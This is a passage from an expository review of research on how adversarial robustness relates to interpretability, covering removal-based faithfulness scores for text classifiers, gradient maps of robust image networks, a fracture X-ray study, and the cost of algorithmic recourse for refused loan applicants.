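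A likely reason, which neither paper states, is how Asthana and colleagues built the benchmark. For the toxicity datasets they attacked only toxic comments, because people disguise abuse to evade filters. Half of each training set was attacked, so if the other half had the usual mix, toxic comments would have risen from about 9 percent of the Wikipedia training texts to about 55 percent. Nearly all the damaged texts in training were toxic, so the classifiers may have learned to treat damage as a sign of toxicity. A harmless comment full of placeholders also looks damaged, so they may classify it as toxic too. Crothers and colleagues do not break their scores down by class, so this explanation remains untested.

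The highest score in the table belongs to a model that no one would want. Training on HotFlip attacks made RoBERTa far more sensitive to masking and raised its flip fidelity on Civil Comments from 5.0 to 86.9. On average, the trained model changed its answer once the tester had masked 13 percent of the tokens. About 92 percent of the comments in that dataset are non-toxic, so most of the flips must have been on harmless comments, where the original model almost never changed its answer.

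The study therefore shows that flip fidelity penalizes removal robustness, but not that adversarially trained models score lower. On the toxicity datasets, those models scored higher. Crothers and colleagues did not publish the 32 classifiers' accuracy under attack, so readers cannot check whether the most adversarially robust classifiers had the lowest scores.

Their results on attacked texts more directly support the idea that high scores go with fragile predictions. Before adversarial training, flip fidelity was higher on texts that an attack had pushed into the wrong class than on ordinary texts in 29 of 32 comparisons. The toxicity figures are hard to interpret because the attacked comments all began as toxic and the ordinary ones were mostly harmless. SST-2 doesn't have this problem, and BERT's score there was 49.1 on ordinary texts and between 69.0 and 87.9 on attacked ones. An attack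 usually changes a few words, and the wrong answer then depends on them. Integrated gradients ranks those words near the top, the tester masks them, and the classifier often returns to its original answer.

Defenders of the scores can also cite this result, because an explanation should identify the attacker's words. Crothers and colleagues agree that the scores are useful for studying attacks. But the high-scoring predictions are wrong, and they score high because small changes to the text are enough to change them.

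### Untrained and retrained classifiers

Before Crothers and colleagues, Zafar and colleagues gave two other reasons to doubt removal scores. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on four datasets: financial headlines, short film reviews, long film reviews, and biographies that the classifier sorts into 28 professions.

The untrained model test checks whether a classifier that has not learned its task gets a bad score. Zafar and colleagues took each trained classifier and randomized only its final layers, which turn the model's internal representation of a text into an answer. On the biographies, accuracy fell from 86 percent to between 1 and 3 percent, which is no better than guessing, but flip fidelity with SHAP explanations rose from about 0.85 to between 0.89 and 0.93. The randomized classifiers also scored higher with every other attribution method.

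The randomized classifiers scored higher even when the tester masked tokens in random order. For BERT, the trained classifier's answer changed after 51 percent of the tokens were masked, and the randomized one's after 25 percent. The randomized classifiers' answers were easier to flip, probably because their top profession had only a slight lead over the other 27. Anyone who used flip fidelity to choose the more interpretable model would have picked the randomized classifier.

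The test is less convincing on the short film reviews, where SHAP explanations of BERT scored 0.78 for the trained classifier and 0.74 for the randomized one. The randomized classifier was right only 21 percent of the time on a task with two classes, so reversing all its answers would make it right 79 percent of the time. It could still tell good reviews from bad ones but had swapped the labels, so the small gap in scores may be due to explanations that reflected a real distinction between the reviews.

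In one case, the random values produced a classifier that gave the same answer to every long film review, and its flip fidelity was about 0. This is a problem for the defenders, who value models whose behavior people can predict, because a model that never changes its answer is as predictable as a model can be. The critics, in turn, can't treat a low score as proof of quality, because a constant classifier has perfect removal robustness and is useless.

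The different initializations test measures the overlap in top-ranked tokens between two classifiers trained from different random starting values. The two classifiers gave the same answer on 88 to 98 percent of the texts, depending on the dataset and model. For comparison, Zafar and colleagues measured this overlap between a trained classifier and its randomized version. The averages are percentages over all 16 combinations of dataset and model.

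| Attribution method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 68 | 69 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

With plain gradients, the explanations for two nearly equivalent classifiers were no more alike than those for a trained classifier and a randomized one. Only SHAP clearly separated the two cases.

This test shows that explanations vary with the starting values, which makes it likely that removal scores do too. Crothers and colleagues cite it as evidence that the scores vary, but Zafar and colleagues published removal scores for only one classifier in each pair. Carton and colleagues provide more direct evidence that scores can vary. They followed RoBERTa through its training and found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency could keep changing considerably after accuracy had settled. A comparison of two models can therefore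 depend on when each stopped training.

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training hate speech classifiers to attend to the words that people marked as evidence. On Portuguese comments, two of the resulting classifiers had accuracies of 90.2 and 90.4 percent but comprehensiveness scores of 0.158 and 0.454. A gap that large may well be real, but Muscato and colleagues used one fixed random seed, so their results do not show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

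Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) ran a larger version of the initialization test in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. They trained 200 classifiers per task with different random seeds and compared the explanations of 100 equally accurate ones. In one task, the sentences contained either "John" or "James", and the classifiers' explanations were almost identical. In another, a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For that class, the average correlation between one classifier's explanation and the mean of the others fell to about 0.7. Attributions can score only words that are in the text, so they can't identify a missing word as the reason for an answer. The same limit applies when a comment is harmless because it contains no insult.

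Researchers have since repeated the untrained-model test on newer methods. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activity into many features. A second language model describes each feature, and a score measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active. In many settings, models with random weights scored about as well as trained ones, and the gap was narrower for models with 6.9 billion parameters than for those with 70 million. The lesson for ranking models is the same, although these are not removal scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends also running every interpretability analysis on a randomized copy of the network, and trusting only results that clearly differ from that baseline.

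### Where removal should change the answer

Defenders can concede the point about harmless comments and still compare models on texts where removing words ought to change the answer. If a comment is toxic because of one insult, a good classifier should stop labeling it toxic once the insult is gone. A classifier that keeps its answer must be relying on something else, such as the topic or the writer's dialect. A low score is then deserved and useful to the developer.

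The critics' wording leaves some room for this reply. An earlier version of *Faithful to Whom?* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) called it "not theoretically sound" to judge interpretability by a measure that penalizes robustness without considering the dataset. The later version says only that considering the dataset is important. Both versions reject cross-model comparison in general, partly because models react unpredictably to masked texts unlike anything in their training data.

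The climate tweet dataset fits the defenders' reply best because it has a neutral class, which is the correct class for a tweet that has lost its emotional words. RoBERTa was the more accurate model on this dataset and also had the higher flip fidelity. SST-2 has no neutral class for a review that has lost the words that express its verdict, and both models never changed their original answer on about 35 percent of the texts.

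Carton and colleagues offer a correction that partly puts the reply into practice. They divide comprehensiveness by the drop that the model shows when it loses the whole text:

normalized comprehensiveness = (drop without the evidence) / (drop without any text)

This correction adjusts for a model's default answer. In a fact-checking dataset, RoBERTa's comprehensiveness was higher for refuted claims than for supported ones, and the correction evened out the difference. On long film reviews, a gap between negative and positive reviews remained. When a model already answers "harmless" to an empty text, the divisor for a harmless comment is close to 0 and the ratio means little. A tester would have to leave such comments out, as the defenders' reply also requires.

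Even on toxic comments, flip fidelity can favor the wrong model. Carton and colleagues show a comment with two personal attacks, only one of which the annotators had highlighted. Removing that one lowered the predicted probability by just 0.001, which was appropriate because the comment was still abusive. Suppose a 20-word comment contains three one-word insults, which are removed one at a time. A classifier that is right at every step changes its prediction when the third insult is removed, and scores 1 − 3/20 = 0.85. A classifier that changes its prediction after the first removal scores 0.95, although two insults remain. For a fair comparison, the tester would have to know how much evidence each text contains and count a premature flip as an error.

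## The case that robustness makes models easier to interpret

Some researchers go further than the critics of removal scores and argue that adversarially robust models are easier to interpret than standard ones. Almost all their evidence comes from image classifiers, and most of it concerns one kind of explanation, the gradient map, an image showing the gradient at each pixel. The map for a standard network usually looks like noise.

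In 2018, Ross and Doshi-Velez trained networks with a penalty on large gradients. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, credit that work with showing that the penalty made models harder to attack and easier to interpret. Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarial training also produced cleaner gradient maps that showed structures from the photograph. They called this an "unexpected benefit", since adversarial training is not meant to produce readable maps. Researchers tried to explain it in several later papers.

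### Distance to the boundary and resemblance to the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start with a linear classifier for two classes. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and chooses the class by the sign of the sum. For an image x and weights z, the smallest change that flips the answer has size

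ρ(x) = |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ × |cos δ|

where ⟨x, z⟩ is the sum of the products, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and δ is the angle between x and z. This is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. The gradient of the sum is z itself, so the same number also measures how closely the gradient map points in the direction of the image. Etmann and colleagues call this second quantity alignment.

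Suppose two linear classifiers score an image with two pixels, (4, 3). Classifier C has weights (4, 3), so its weighted sum is 16 + 9 = 25. Dividing by the length of the weights, 5, puts the image at a distance of 5 from the decision boundary. Classifier D has weights (4, −3), so its sum is 16 − 9 = 7 and its distance is 1.4. C is harder to attack because the image is farther from its boundary, and its gradient map is an exact copy of the image, while D's map shows the second pixel with the wrong sign.

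Flip fidelity ranks these two classifiers in the opposite order. Setting the first pixel to 0 leaves C with a sum of 9 and the same answer, while D's sum falls to −9 and its answer changes. D therefore scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. C's answer never changes, so it scores 0.

Distance and alignment are no longer equal when the classifier adds a constant. If D adds 18 to its sum, the total is 25 and the distance is 5, the same as C's, but D's gradient doesn't change and its alignment is still 1.4. Neural networks normally contain many such constants. The networks are also nonlinear, so the gradient at an image may not describe the boundary some distance away. With more than two classes, the distance depends on the difference between the gradients of the predicted class and the next-highest-scoring class, but a gradient map usually shows only the predicted class's gradient.

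Etmann and colleagues tested how well the relationship holds in real networks. They trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs), using gradient penalties of different strengths. Across the ImageNet networks, median alignment rose with median robustness. Across the MNIST networks, it rose and then leveled off. When they compared images within a single network, robustness and alignment were closely correlated on MNIST but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. A photograph far from the decision boundary therefore doesn't necessarily have a readable saliency map.

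Alignment is also a questionable measure of interpretability. A gradient map that copied a whole photograph, background included, would have the highest possible alignment but would not show which parts mattered. Etmann and colleagues themselves warn against equating alignment with interpretability.

### Gradients that point to the boundary

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) argues that an explanation of a classification should show what puts the image on one side of the decision boundary, and that the faithful answer is the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. This argument doesn't rely on resemblance. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the normal everywhere. In a typical deep network, the boundary consists of many flat pieces, and the gradient at an image may be perpendicular to the extension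 of a piece other than the nearest one.

They prove a bound on the error. Suppose that the gradient g changes by at most λ per unit of distance around the image x, and that the nearest boundary point x′ lies within that region and has the normal n. Then

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ × ‖x − x′‖

Robust networks tend to have smoother gradients and so a smaller λ. But robustness also moves the boundary further away, which increases the second factor. The bound therefore tightens only if λ falls faster than the distance grows.

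On ImageNet photographs, Wang and colleagues compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at the closest boundary point their attacks could find. The difference was 8.48 for a standard ResNet-50 and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three adversarially trained versions. This fits their account but probably exaggerates the effect, because adversarial training also shrinks gradients, as Lunk and colleagues measured, and two short vectors are close together whatever their directions. The gradients were not scaled to length 1 to correct for this, since two vectors of that length can differ by at most 2, and the standard model's difference was 8.48.

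In the same work, Wang and colleagues compute integrated gradients with the nearest adversarial example as the baseline instead of a black image. The resulting maps are sharper even for standard networks. Some of the noise in ordinary maps must therefore come from the explanation method, and a developer can reduce it without retraining the model.

### Why robust models have cleaner gradients

Lunk and colleagues explain why the maps of adversarially trained networks are sparse, with most pixels close to zero. Suppose an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. Against a linear classifier with weights wᵢ, the worst attack shifts the sum by

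ε × Σᵢ |wᵢ|

For a linear model to resist a perturbation that changes each pixel by at most ε, training has to reduce the sum of the absolute weights. Statisticians have long known that penalizing this sum drives many weights to zero. In a nonlinear network, the gradient at each image takes the place of the weights. Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training. As the amount of data and the width of the network grow and ε shrinks, the trained networks approach a classifier that, among the most accurate ones possible, minimizes a combination of average gradient size and complexity.

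In experiments with deeper networks, even a small ε that hardly affected accuracy made the gradients sparser. However, training against attacks limited in total Euclidean size rather than per pixel did not increase sparsity on the measure used for this comparison. Sparsity therefore depends on the kind of attack used in training and doesn't follow from robustness in general.

Defenders of removal scores value models that depend on few inputs, so this result gives them a reason to like robust models. But removing a pixel with a gradient of zero can still change the model's output, as the earlier integrated gradients example showed.

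Sparsity doesn't explain why the remaining pixels tend to be the sensible ones. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) starts from the fact that most combinations of pixels look like static. Realistic images occupy a thin, curved surface, called a manifold, within the space of all combinations. A small step along this surface produces another realistic image, such as the same dog with its head slightly turned, while a step off it adds static.

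Let g be the model's gradient at an image and g⊥ the part of it that points off the surface. When someone adds a little random noise, the output changes by roughly the product of the gradient and the noise. The average squared change is then proportional to ‖g‖² for all the noise and to ‖g⊥‖² for the part that lies off the surface. The ratio

‖g⊥‖² / ‖g‖²

is therefore both the share of the model's sensitivity that is due to static and the share of the gradient that looks like static. If the gradient has length 3 along the surface and 1 off it, both shares are 1/10. A model that ignores static must have a gradient that resembles a realistic change to the picture.

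A realistic change could still be a change to the background. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which doesn't. When the task is to tell cats from dogs, the animal is the signal, and the background is the distractor if it has no statistical connection with the label. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie entirely on the signal. They also hypothesize that people find gradients meaningful exactly when the gradients lie on the signal, and that robust networks are in practice insensitive to changes outside the signal. Their experiments with several kinds of robust training support the second hypothesis.

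The division no longer holds when a dataset has many varied classes, because backgrounds then also carry information about the class. The account also doesn't imply that more robustness is always better. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish weak, "bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which differ in accuracy and gradient quality.

### DiffROAR and BlockMNIST

Readable maps may still be wrong about what matters. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients really carry more information about the class than those with the smallest. Their score, DiffROAR, builds on an earlier procedure called remove and retrain (ROAR), and they compute it in four steps:

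1. Train a standard or robust network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients.
2. Make two altered copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top-ranked k percent of the pixels in each image, the other only the bottom-ranked k percent, and zeros replace the rest.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy.
4. Subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

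If the new networks reach 80 percent accuracy with the top pixels and 65 percent with the bottom ones, DiffROAR is 15 points. A random ranking gives 0 on average, and a negative value means the gradients rank less useful pixels above more useful ones. Flip fidelity penalizes robust models for keeping their answers when pixels disappear. DiffROAR avoids this penalty because newly trained networks classify the masked images.

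Shah and colleagues applied the test to four image datasets, averaging over five runs. Small standard networks trained on photographs of house numbers passed, but standard networks trained on other datasets could fail badly. Adversarially trained networks passed consistently. The networks are small by current standards, and the datasets had at most ten classes.

Retraining shows which pixels are useful to a new network, but the original network may have used different ones. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew in advance which part of each image was informative. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten digit that determines the class. The null block always contains the same square pattern with two diagonals, so it gives no information about the class.

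The gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to "feature leakage", in which a standard network's gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. If the digit is at the bottom, the gradient also highlights the top, because many training images have their digit there. Shah and colleagues prove that this happens on a simplified version of the dataset for very wide standard networks with one hidden layer.

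BlockMNIST is the best evidence in this section that robust training improves explanations, because it compares the maps with a known answer rather than with people's expectations. But it tests only gradients. A standard network may be sensitive to small changes in the null block, in which case its gradient measures that sensitivity correctly but is a poor guide to the evidence for the class. Another explanation method might find the digit in both kinds of network. The experiment shows that gradients work better on robust models, but it doesn't establish the broader claim that robust models are easier to interpret.

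### Fracture X-rays

Doctors care more about whether an explanation highlights the right region than about gradients. *Secure Diagnostics* (Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of six fracture detectors with expert annotations. Five came from RobustBench, a public collection of robust image networks, and the sixth was a standard network. The researchers kept the networks' existing image features and retrained only the final layer, using 9,246 X-rays.

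In 69 X-rays of fractures, orthopedic surgeons marked the points they considered critical for the diagnosis. (The paper's summary mentions one surgeon, but its evaluation mentions two.) Coverage is the share of those points that fall within a map's highest-ranked pixels. The table gives coverage for the top 15 percent of pixels, with accuracy before and after an attack. All figures are percentages, and the network names are the study's own.

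| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Coverage, gradients | Coverage, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 99.21 | 86.96 | 62.72 | 57.36 |
| Swin | 97.63 | 82.21 | 59.08 | 53.34 |
| NIG | 97.63 | 79.45 | 47.99 | 45.74 |
| Revisiting | 99.01 | 78.85 | 60.88 | 52.36 |
| Light | 98.62 | 69.37 | 40.47 | 24.78 |
| Standard | 93.48 | 0 | 25.84 | 10.59 |

The standard network did worst with both methods. Picking 15 percent of the pixels at random would cover about 15 percent of the points, so the standard network's integrated gradients did no better than chance. The most robust network did best. Among the networks in between, coverage did not always rise with robustness. Revisiting was slightly less robust than NIG but had much higher coverage.

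Najafi and colleagues conclude that robustness brings explanations closer to a doctor's reasoning. But their comparison can't separate the effect of robustness from differences in architecture and accuracy. The standard network had an error rate of 6.5 percent on ordinary X-rays, against at most 2.4 percent for the others, and a detector that is worse at finding fractures might well have worse maps for that reason alone. A fairer test would train the same architecture with and without attacks and compare versions of equal accuracy.

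A map can also be faithful to the model and still disagree with surgeons. If a detector relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful map would highlight the label and get low coverage. The low coverage would give the doctor good reason to be wary of the model, but it would not mean that the model was hard to interpret.

### Where the advantage disappears

Researchers have often said that robust models also have more stable attributions. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) confirmed this on several smaller image datasets but not on ImageNet. They made small random changes to ImageNet photographs and measured the overlap between the top-ranked pixels before and after. A second version of the measure also counts pixels that moved by up to three positions.

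| Attribution method | Exact overlap, standard | Exact overlap, adversarially trained | Tolerant overlap, standard | Tolerant overlap, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

With exact overlap, adversarial training made gradients and integrated gradients less stable. It made DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input, much more stable. With the tolerant measure, adversarial training changed the stability of the two gradient-based methods only slightly, increasing one and decreasing the other. Whether the robust ResNet-50 has more stable explanations therefore depends on the attribution method and on how strictly the measure penalizes shifts of a few pixels.

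Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found similarly mixed results in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. Adversarial training usually made gradient maps sparser and more stable on the paper's input-side measure. But it could make the maps less stable on the output-side measure, and they changed noticeably under alterations that left the prediction the same. Adding a step that smooths the network's internal feature maps improved stability and kept most of the sparsity and robustness. People also rated the smoothed explanations more highly.

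Most of the theory also depends on properties of images. A person can recognize a dog in a gradient map because neighboring pixels form shapes, and text has no counterpart to that or to faint noise. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, reviews conflicts between desirable properties of AI systems and concludes that the link between robust features and patterns people can recognize does not extend to some other kinds of data, where adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. The text results from Yoo and Qi and from Crothers and colleagues don't settle the matter, because they rely on removal scores. Researchers have also studied whether robust language models use smaller circuits, the sets of internal components that carry out a task.

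### Scores that count robustness as interpretability

Some scores favor robust models by construction. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, prove that an attack cannot change a prediction without changing the explanation, provided that the attributions for each class add up to the model's score for that class. Let y be the original class, y′ the class after the attack, and f the model's scores. The total change in the attributions for y must be at least as large as the fall in f for y, and the total change for y′ at least as large as the rise in f for y′. For the attack to succeed, these two movements together must close the original gap between the classes. The average change in the two explanations is therefore at least

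½ × (f_y(x) − f_y′(x))

If the original scores are 6 and 2, any successful attack changes the explanations by at least 2 on average, however small the change to the image. No attack can succeed on a model whose explanations never change that much. Boopathy and colleagues use this result to train robust networks by stabilizing their explanations. When a stability score includes attacks that change the prediction, part of its correlation with adversarial robustness follows mathematically from the same result.

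The circularity is plainer in Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024), *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*. They combine a standard image network with a generative classifier, which models what the images of each class look like. They treat adversarial examples as counterfactual explanations, meaning altered inputs that receive a different answer. They count a model as more interpretable if an attack needs a larger change to the image, or more steps to push accuracy down to 40 percent. Both are measures of adversarial robustness, so these definitions largely guaranteed the clear correlation they report between robustness and interpretability.

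Only one of the researchers' scores did not count resistance to attack. To compute it, they removed the 30 percent of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest, retrained each model and measured how much accuracy it lost. A larger loss meant a better score. Their own most robust model scored highest, at 0.74. But GBZ-CONV9, which they describe as the most robust of the earlier models, scored 0.43, below the 0.48 of VGG16, an ordinary network that their attacks fooled easily. On this score, the correlation between robustness and interpretability no longer held across the models.

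## The case that some explanations need decisions that are easy to change

Zhao and colleagues counted an image classifier as more interpretable when an attacker needed a larger change to alter its answer. But a refused loan applicant who wants to know what to change to get the loan would prefer a smaller change. On this view, robustness and explanation conflict in some cases, regardless of the faults of removal scores.

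Researchers call a counterfactual explanation algorithmic recourse when it serves as advice on how to get a different answer. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a lender who tells a refused applicant to raise their credit score by 50 points. For an applicant x and a model M, the basic method looks for the closest input that the model accepts:

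minimize d(x, x′) over all x′ with M(x′) = accept

The distance d(x, x′) is called the cost of the recourse and roughly measures the applicant's effort. Validity is the share of recourse that gets the desired answer. Some researchers check validity on the model used to refuse the applicant, others on the updated model that may have replaced it by the time the applicant reapplies.

### Why a robust refusal costs more to reverse

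Suppose a model gives the same answer to every input within distance r of x. A counterfactual must get a different answer, so it has to lie further away than that:

cost > r

Suppose a lender's past borrowers all defaulted if their credit score was 600 or less, and all repaid if it was 720 or more. A rule that approves applicants at 610 and a rule that approves them at 660 both sort these borrowers perfectly. The 660 rule is more robust, because every borrower is at least 60 points from the threshold, compared with at least 10 under the 610 rule. But an applicant refused with a score of 600 would need 60 more points to be approved under the 660 rule, and only 10 more under the 610 rule.

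No explanation method can remove the extra 50 points. The lender may find its advice with gradients, by random search or by reading the rule, but an applicant with 650 still fails the 660 rule. Flip fidelity for robust text classifiers is limited in the same way, with masked words in place of distance. But a tester masks words only to learn what the model relies on, and could learn that in other ways, while the applicant needs the decision itself to change.

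The limit applies only where the model's refusal is robust. Adversarial training teaches a model to keep the correct answer, so it pushes the model toward approving an applicant who would have repaid and may make recourse easier for that applicant.

### Recourse from adversarially trained models

Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, measured the effect on three datasets, which cover 1,000 credit applicants, the incomes of 48,842 people in US census data, and 18,876 defendants released on bail. The researchers trained logistic regression, a linear model, and small neural networks at eight training radii from 0 to 0.3, where a radius of 0 gives a standard model.

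They generated recourse with four methods. SCFE changes the input to move its score toward a target, while penalizing distance from the original input. Growing Spheres samples random points around the input, widening the search until one gets the desired answer. C-CHVAE searches a compressed representation of the data, so that its suggestions resemble real records. ROAR looks for changes to the input that would still work if the model changed slightly.

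Recourse always required larger changes to the input for the adversarially trained models than for the standard ones, and the gap grew with the training radius. On the census data, the gap stayed about the same when Krishna and colleagues made the networks deeper or wider. Validity fell as the radius grew and averaged zero at radii above 0.2.

Validity fell partly for the same reason that cost rose. Each search had limited resources and could stop before it got far enough from the applicant to find valid recourse. A longer search might have found recourse that was valid but costly. In some cases there may have been none to find. A model that refused everyone, for example, would resist every attack but offer no recourse.

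The direction of these effects comes from the experiments, not from the theorems that accompany them. For linear models, the cost theorem has the form

|cost for the standard model − cost for the robust model| ≤ B

where B grows with the training radius and the number of features. If the standard model's cost is 5 and B is 3, the robust model's cost could be anything from 2 to 8. B is also above zero when the training radius is zero, although the two models are then identical. A second theorem gives a condition under which the standard model should have the higher validity. But its proof derives the condition from that conclusion, when it should derive the conclusion from the condition.

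### A separate radius for each person

Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, accept that if a model is robust within a radius, no change smaller than that radius can provide recourse, but they object to using the same radius for everyone. With a fixed radius of 0.2, training tries to make the model resist changes of up to 0.2 even around a borrower who is only 0.05 away from borrowers of the other class.

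Adaptive adversarial training keeps the usual training objective but gives each example its own radius instead of a shared ε. After each pass through the data, the radius grows if an attack on that example failed and shrinks if it succeeded. Examples farther from the other class therefore end up with larger radii. A related method, max-margin training, pushes the decision boundary away from correctly classified examples, up to a set distance, and trains on misclassified ones as usual.

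Hardy and colleagues trained seven networks on each of three datasets: the census data, 9,871 records of home equity credit lines, and 150,000 borrowers from a credit-scoring competition called Give Me Some Credit. For each dataset, one network was standard, four used fixed radii between 0.05 and 0.2, one used adaptive radii, and one used max-margin training. They then computed recourse for 1,000 people who had been refused, using SCFE, Growing Spheres and C-CHVAE.

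With both adaptive methods, recourse required smaller changes than with fixed-radius training. Max-margin training did best, requiring changes close in size to the standard model's, with little loss of accuracy. It also made the networks moderately more robust than standard training did. Fixed-radius networks resisted attacks better within their training radius, but their resistance dropped more sharply beyond it.

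Hardy and colleagues found it unintuitive that max-margin training added robustness while making recourse barely harder for applicants. Their count of refusals that applicants could reverse without moving any feature by as much as 0.05 suggests an explanation. Such reversals were about as common with max-margin training as with standard training, and each one is also a successful attack of that size. At that size, then, the training probably did little to protect refusals, and any gain in robustness came mainly from other predictions, such as approvals.

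Protecting approvals doesn't disadvantage refused applicants, but a lender most needs to protect refusals, because someone who wants to trick it into granting a loan starts from a refusal. To stop small manipulations, the model has to ignore small changes to refused applications, and the minimum-distance argument then applies in full.

### Features that applicants cannot change

The studies by Krishna and Hardy measure the effort of changing a decision as plain distance, without accounting for how hard each feature is to change. This omission matters because a robust model can require less effort from an applicant who can change only some features.

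Suppose one lending rule gives savings a weight of 0.6 and age a weight of 0.8, and an applicant falls 3 short of the threshold. The nearest approved point is 3 away, but reaching it requires the applicant to get older. Through savings alone, the applicant would have to add 5 (3/0.6). A second rule gives savings a weight of 1 and ignores age, and the applicant falls 4 short. The nearest approved point is now 4 away, and the applicant can reach it by saving 4 more. The second rule is harder to attack because the nearest approved point is farther away, yet the applicant needs to save only 4 instead of 5.

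Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, tried to train models with this property. They generated counterfactuals during training and penalized the model when the finished counterfactuals didn't resemble real members of the target class. They also reused unfinished counterfactuals, which differ only slightly from the original input, as adversarial examples. The penalty ignored features people cannot change, which should lead the model to rely on them less.

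The resulting models were much more robust than standard ones. Across nine datasets, the cost of recourse that did not change the protected features was 18 percent lower on average, but the results varied widely. The table shows the four real tabular datasets, where the protected feature was always an age. Each pair of figures gives the standard model first.

| Dataset | Change in cost | Validity | Sensitivity to age |
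|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | −4% | 0.99, 0.70 | 0.74, 0.48 |
| California housing | −44% | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.05, 0.04 |
| Credit card default | +18% | 1.00, 0.74 | 0.20, 0.00 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −66% | 1.00, 0.97 | 0.16, 0.71 |

On California housing, recourse required much smaller changes and every search still succeeded, so robustness and easier recourse can improve together. The reason is unclear, because sensitivity to age barely changed. On Give Me Some Credit, where the required changes shrank most, sensitivity to age rose and accuracy on ordinary inputs dropped substantially.

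On the credit card data, the model stopped using age, but recourse required larger changes and about a quarter of the searches for it failed. The average size of the changes excludes people for whom the search failed. Altmeyer and colleagues say their training can make the required changes larger because it removes small changes that would only have fooled the model.

### Gaming and improvement

Lenders should not always offer an easy route to approval. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes gaming from real improvement. Opening dummy credit card accounts may improve an applicant's credit score without making them any more likely to repay, whereas paying off a debt may improve the score and also make them a safer borrower.

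If each action raises the score by 20 points, the two changes are the same size when measured by distance. A model that is robust to 20-point changes refuses both applicants. Refusing the applicant with the dummy accounts is right, but refusing the one who paid off the debt is wrong if repayment made the loan safe. Adversarial training cannot distinguish the two cases when it defines a small change only by distance. The conflict with recourse is therefore most serious when a small change makes a real difference to the risk.

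König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, used simulations with known causes to compare advice aimed only at acceptance with advice aimed also at real improvement. In one simulation, an employer's model predicts programming skill from facts such as a university degree and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Methods designed only to get applicants accepted always told them to work on their GitHub profiles, for example by adding more commits (saved changes to code). Almost none of the applicants who followed this advice became qualified. König and colleagues' own method recommends only changes to the causes of skill, such as getting a degree or gaining experience. This advice takes more effort to follow, but it usually led to both improvement and acceptance.

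They also prove a link between the two. Let γ be the probability that the advice makes the person qualified, and t the score above which the model accepts. If the model's expected score after the change equals γ, then

probability of acceptance ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the applicant has at least a 90 percent chance of acceptance.

The acceptance-only advice was also less durable. König and colleagues fitted other models to the same data with similar accuracy, and these were unlikely to accept people who had followed it. People who had followed the improvement advice were accepted almost as often as before. Avasarala and colleagues point out that if many applicants game a model, its predictions get worse, the lender retrains it, and the old advice stops working. Both groups assume that the causes are known, but real lenders rarely know them.

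### Advice that outlasts the model

Even honest improvement takes time, and the lender may replace its model in the meantime. In *ElliCE*, Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) search for advice that works across many nearly equally accurate models, because advice that works for one may fail for another. Researchers call this robust recourse, where "robust" describes the advice rather than the model. On the bail data, Krishna and colleagues found that SCFE's recourse became less robust as the model became more robust.

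Robust recourse has its own cost. Ganesh and colleagues ran 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets and found that the advice most likely to survive an update tended to push people toward the majority's typical profile. It also tended to widen the gap in burden between demographic groups. They propose that the lender share the work by training several replacement models and choosing one that honors the earlier advice. If each candidate would honor it with probability p, the chance that at least one of k candidates does is

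1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

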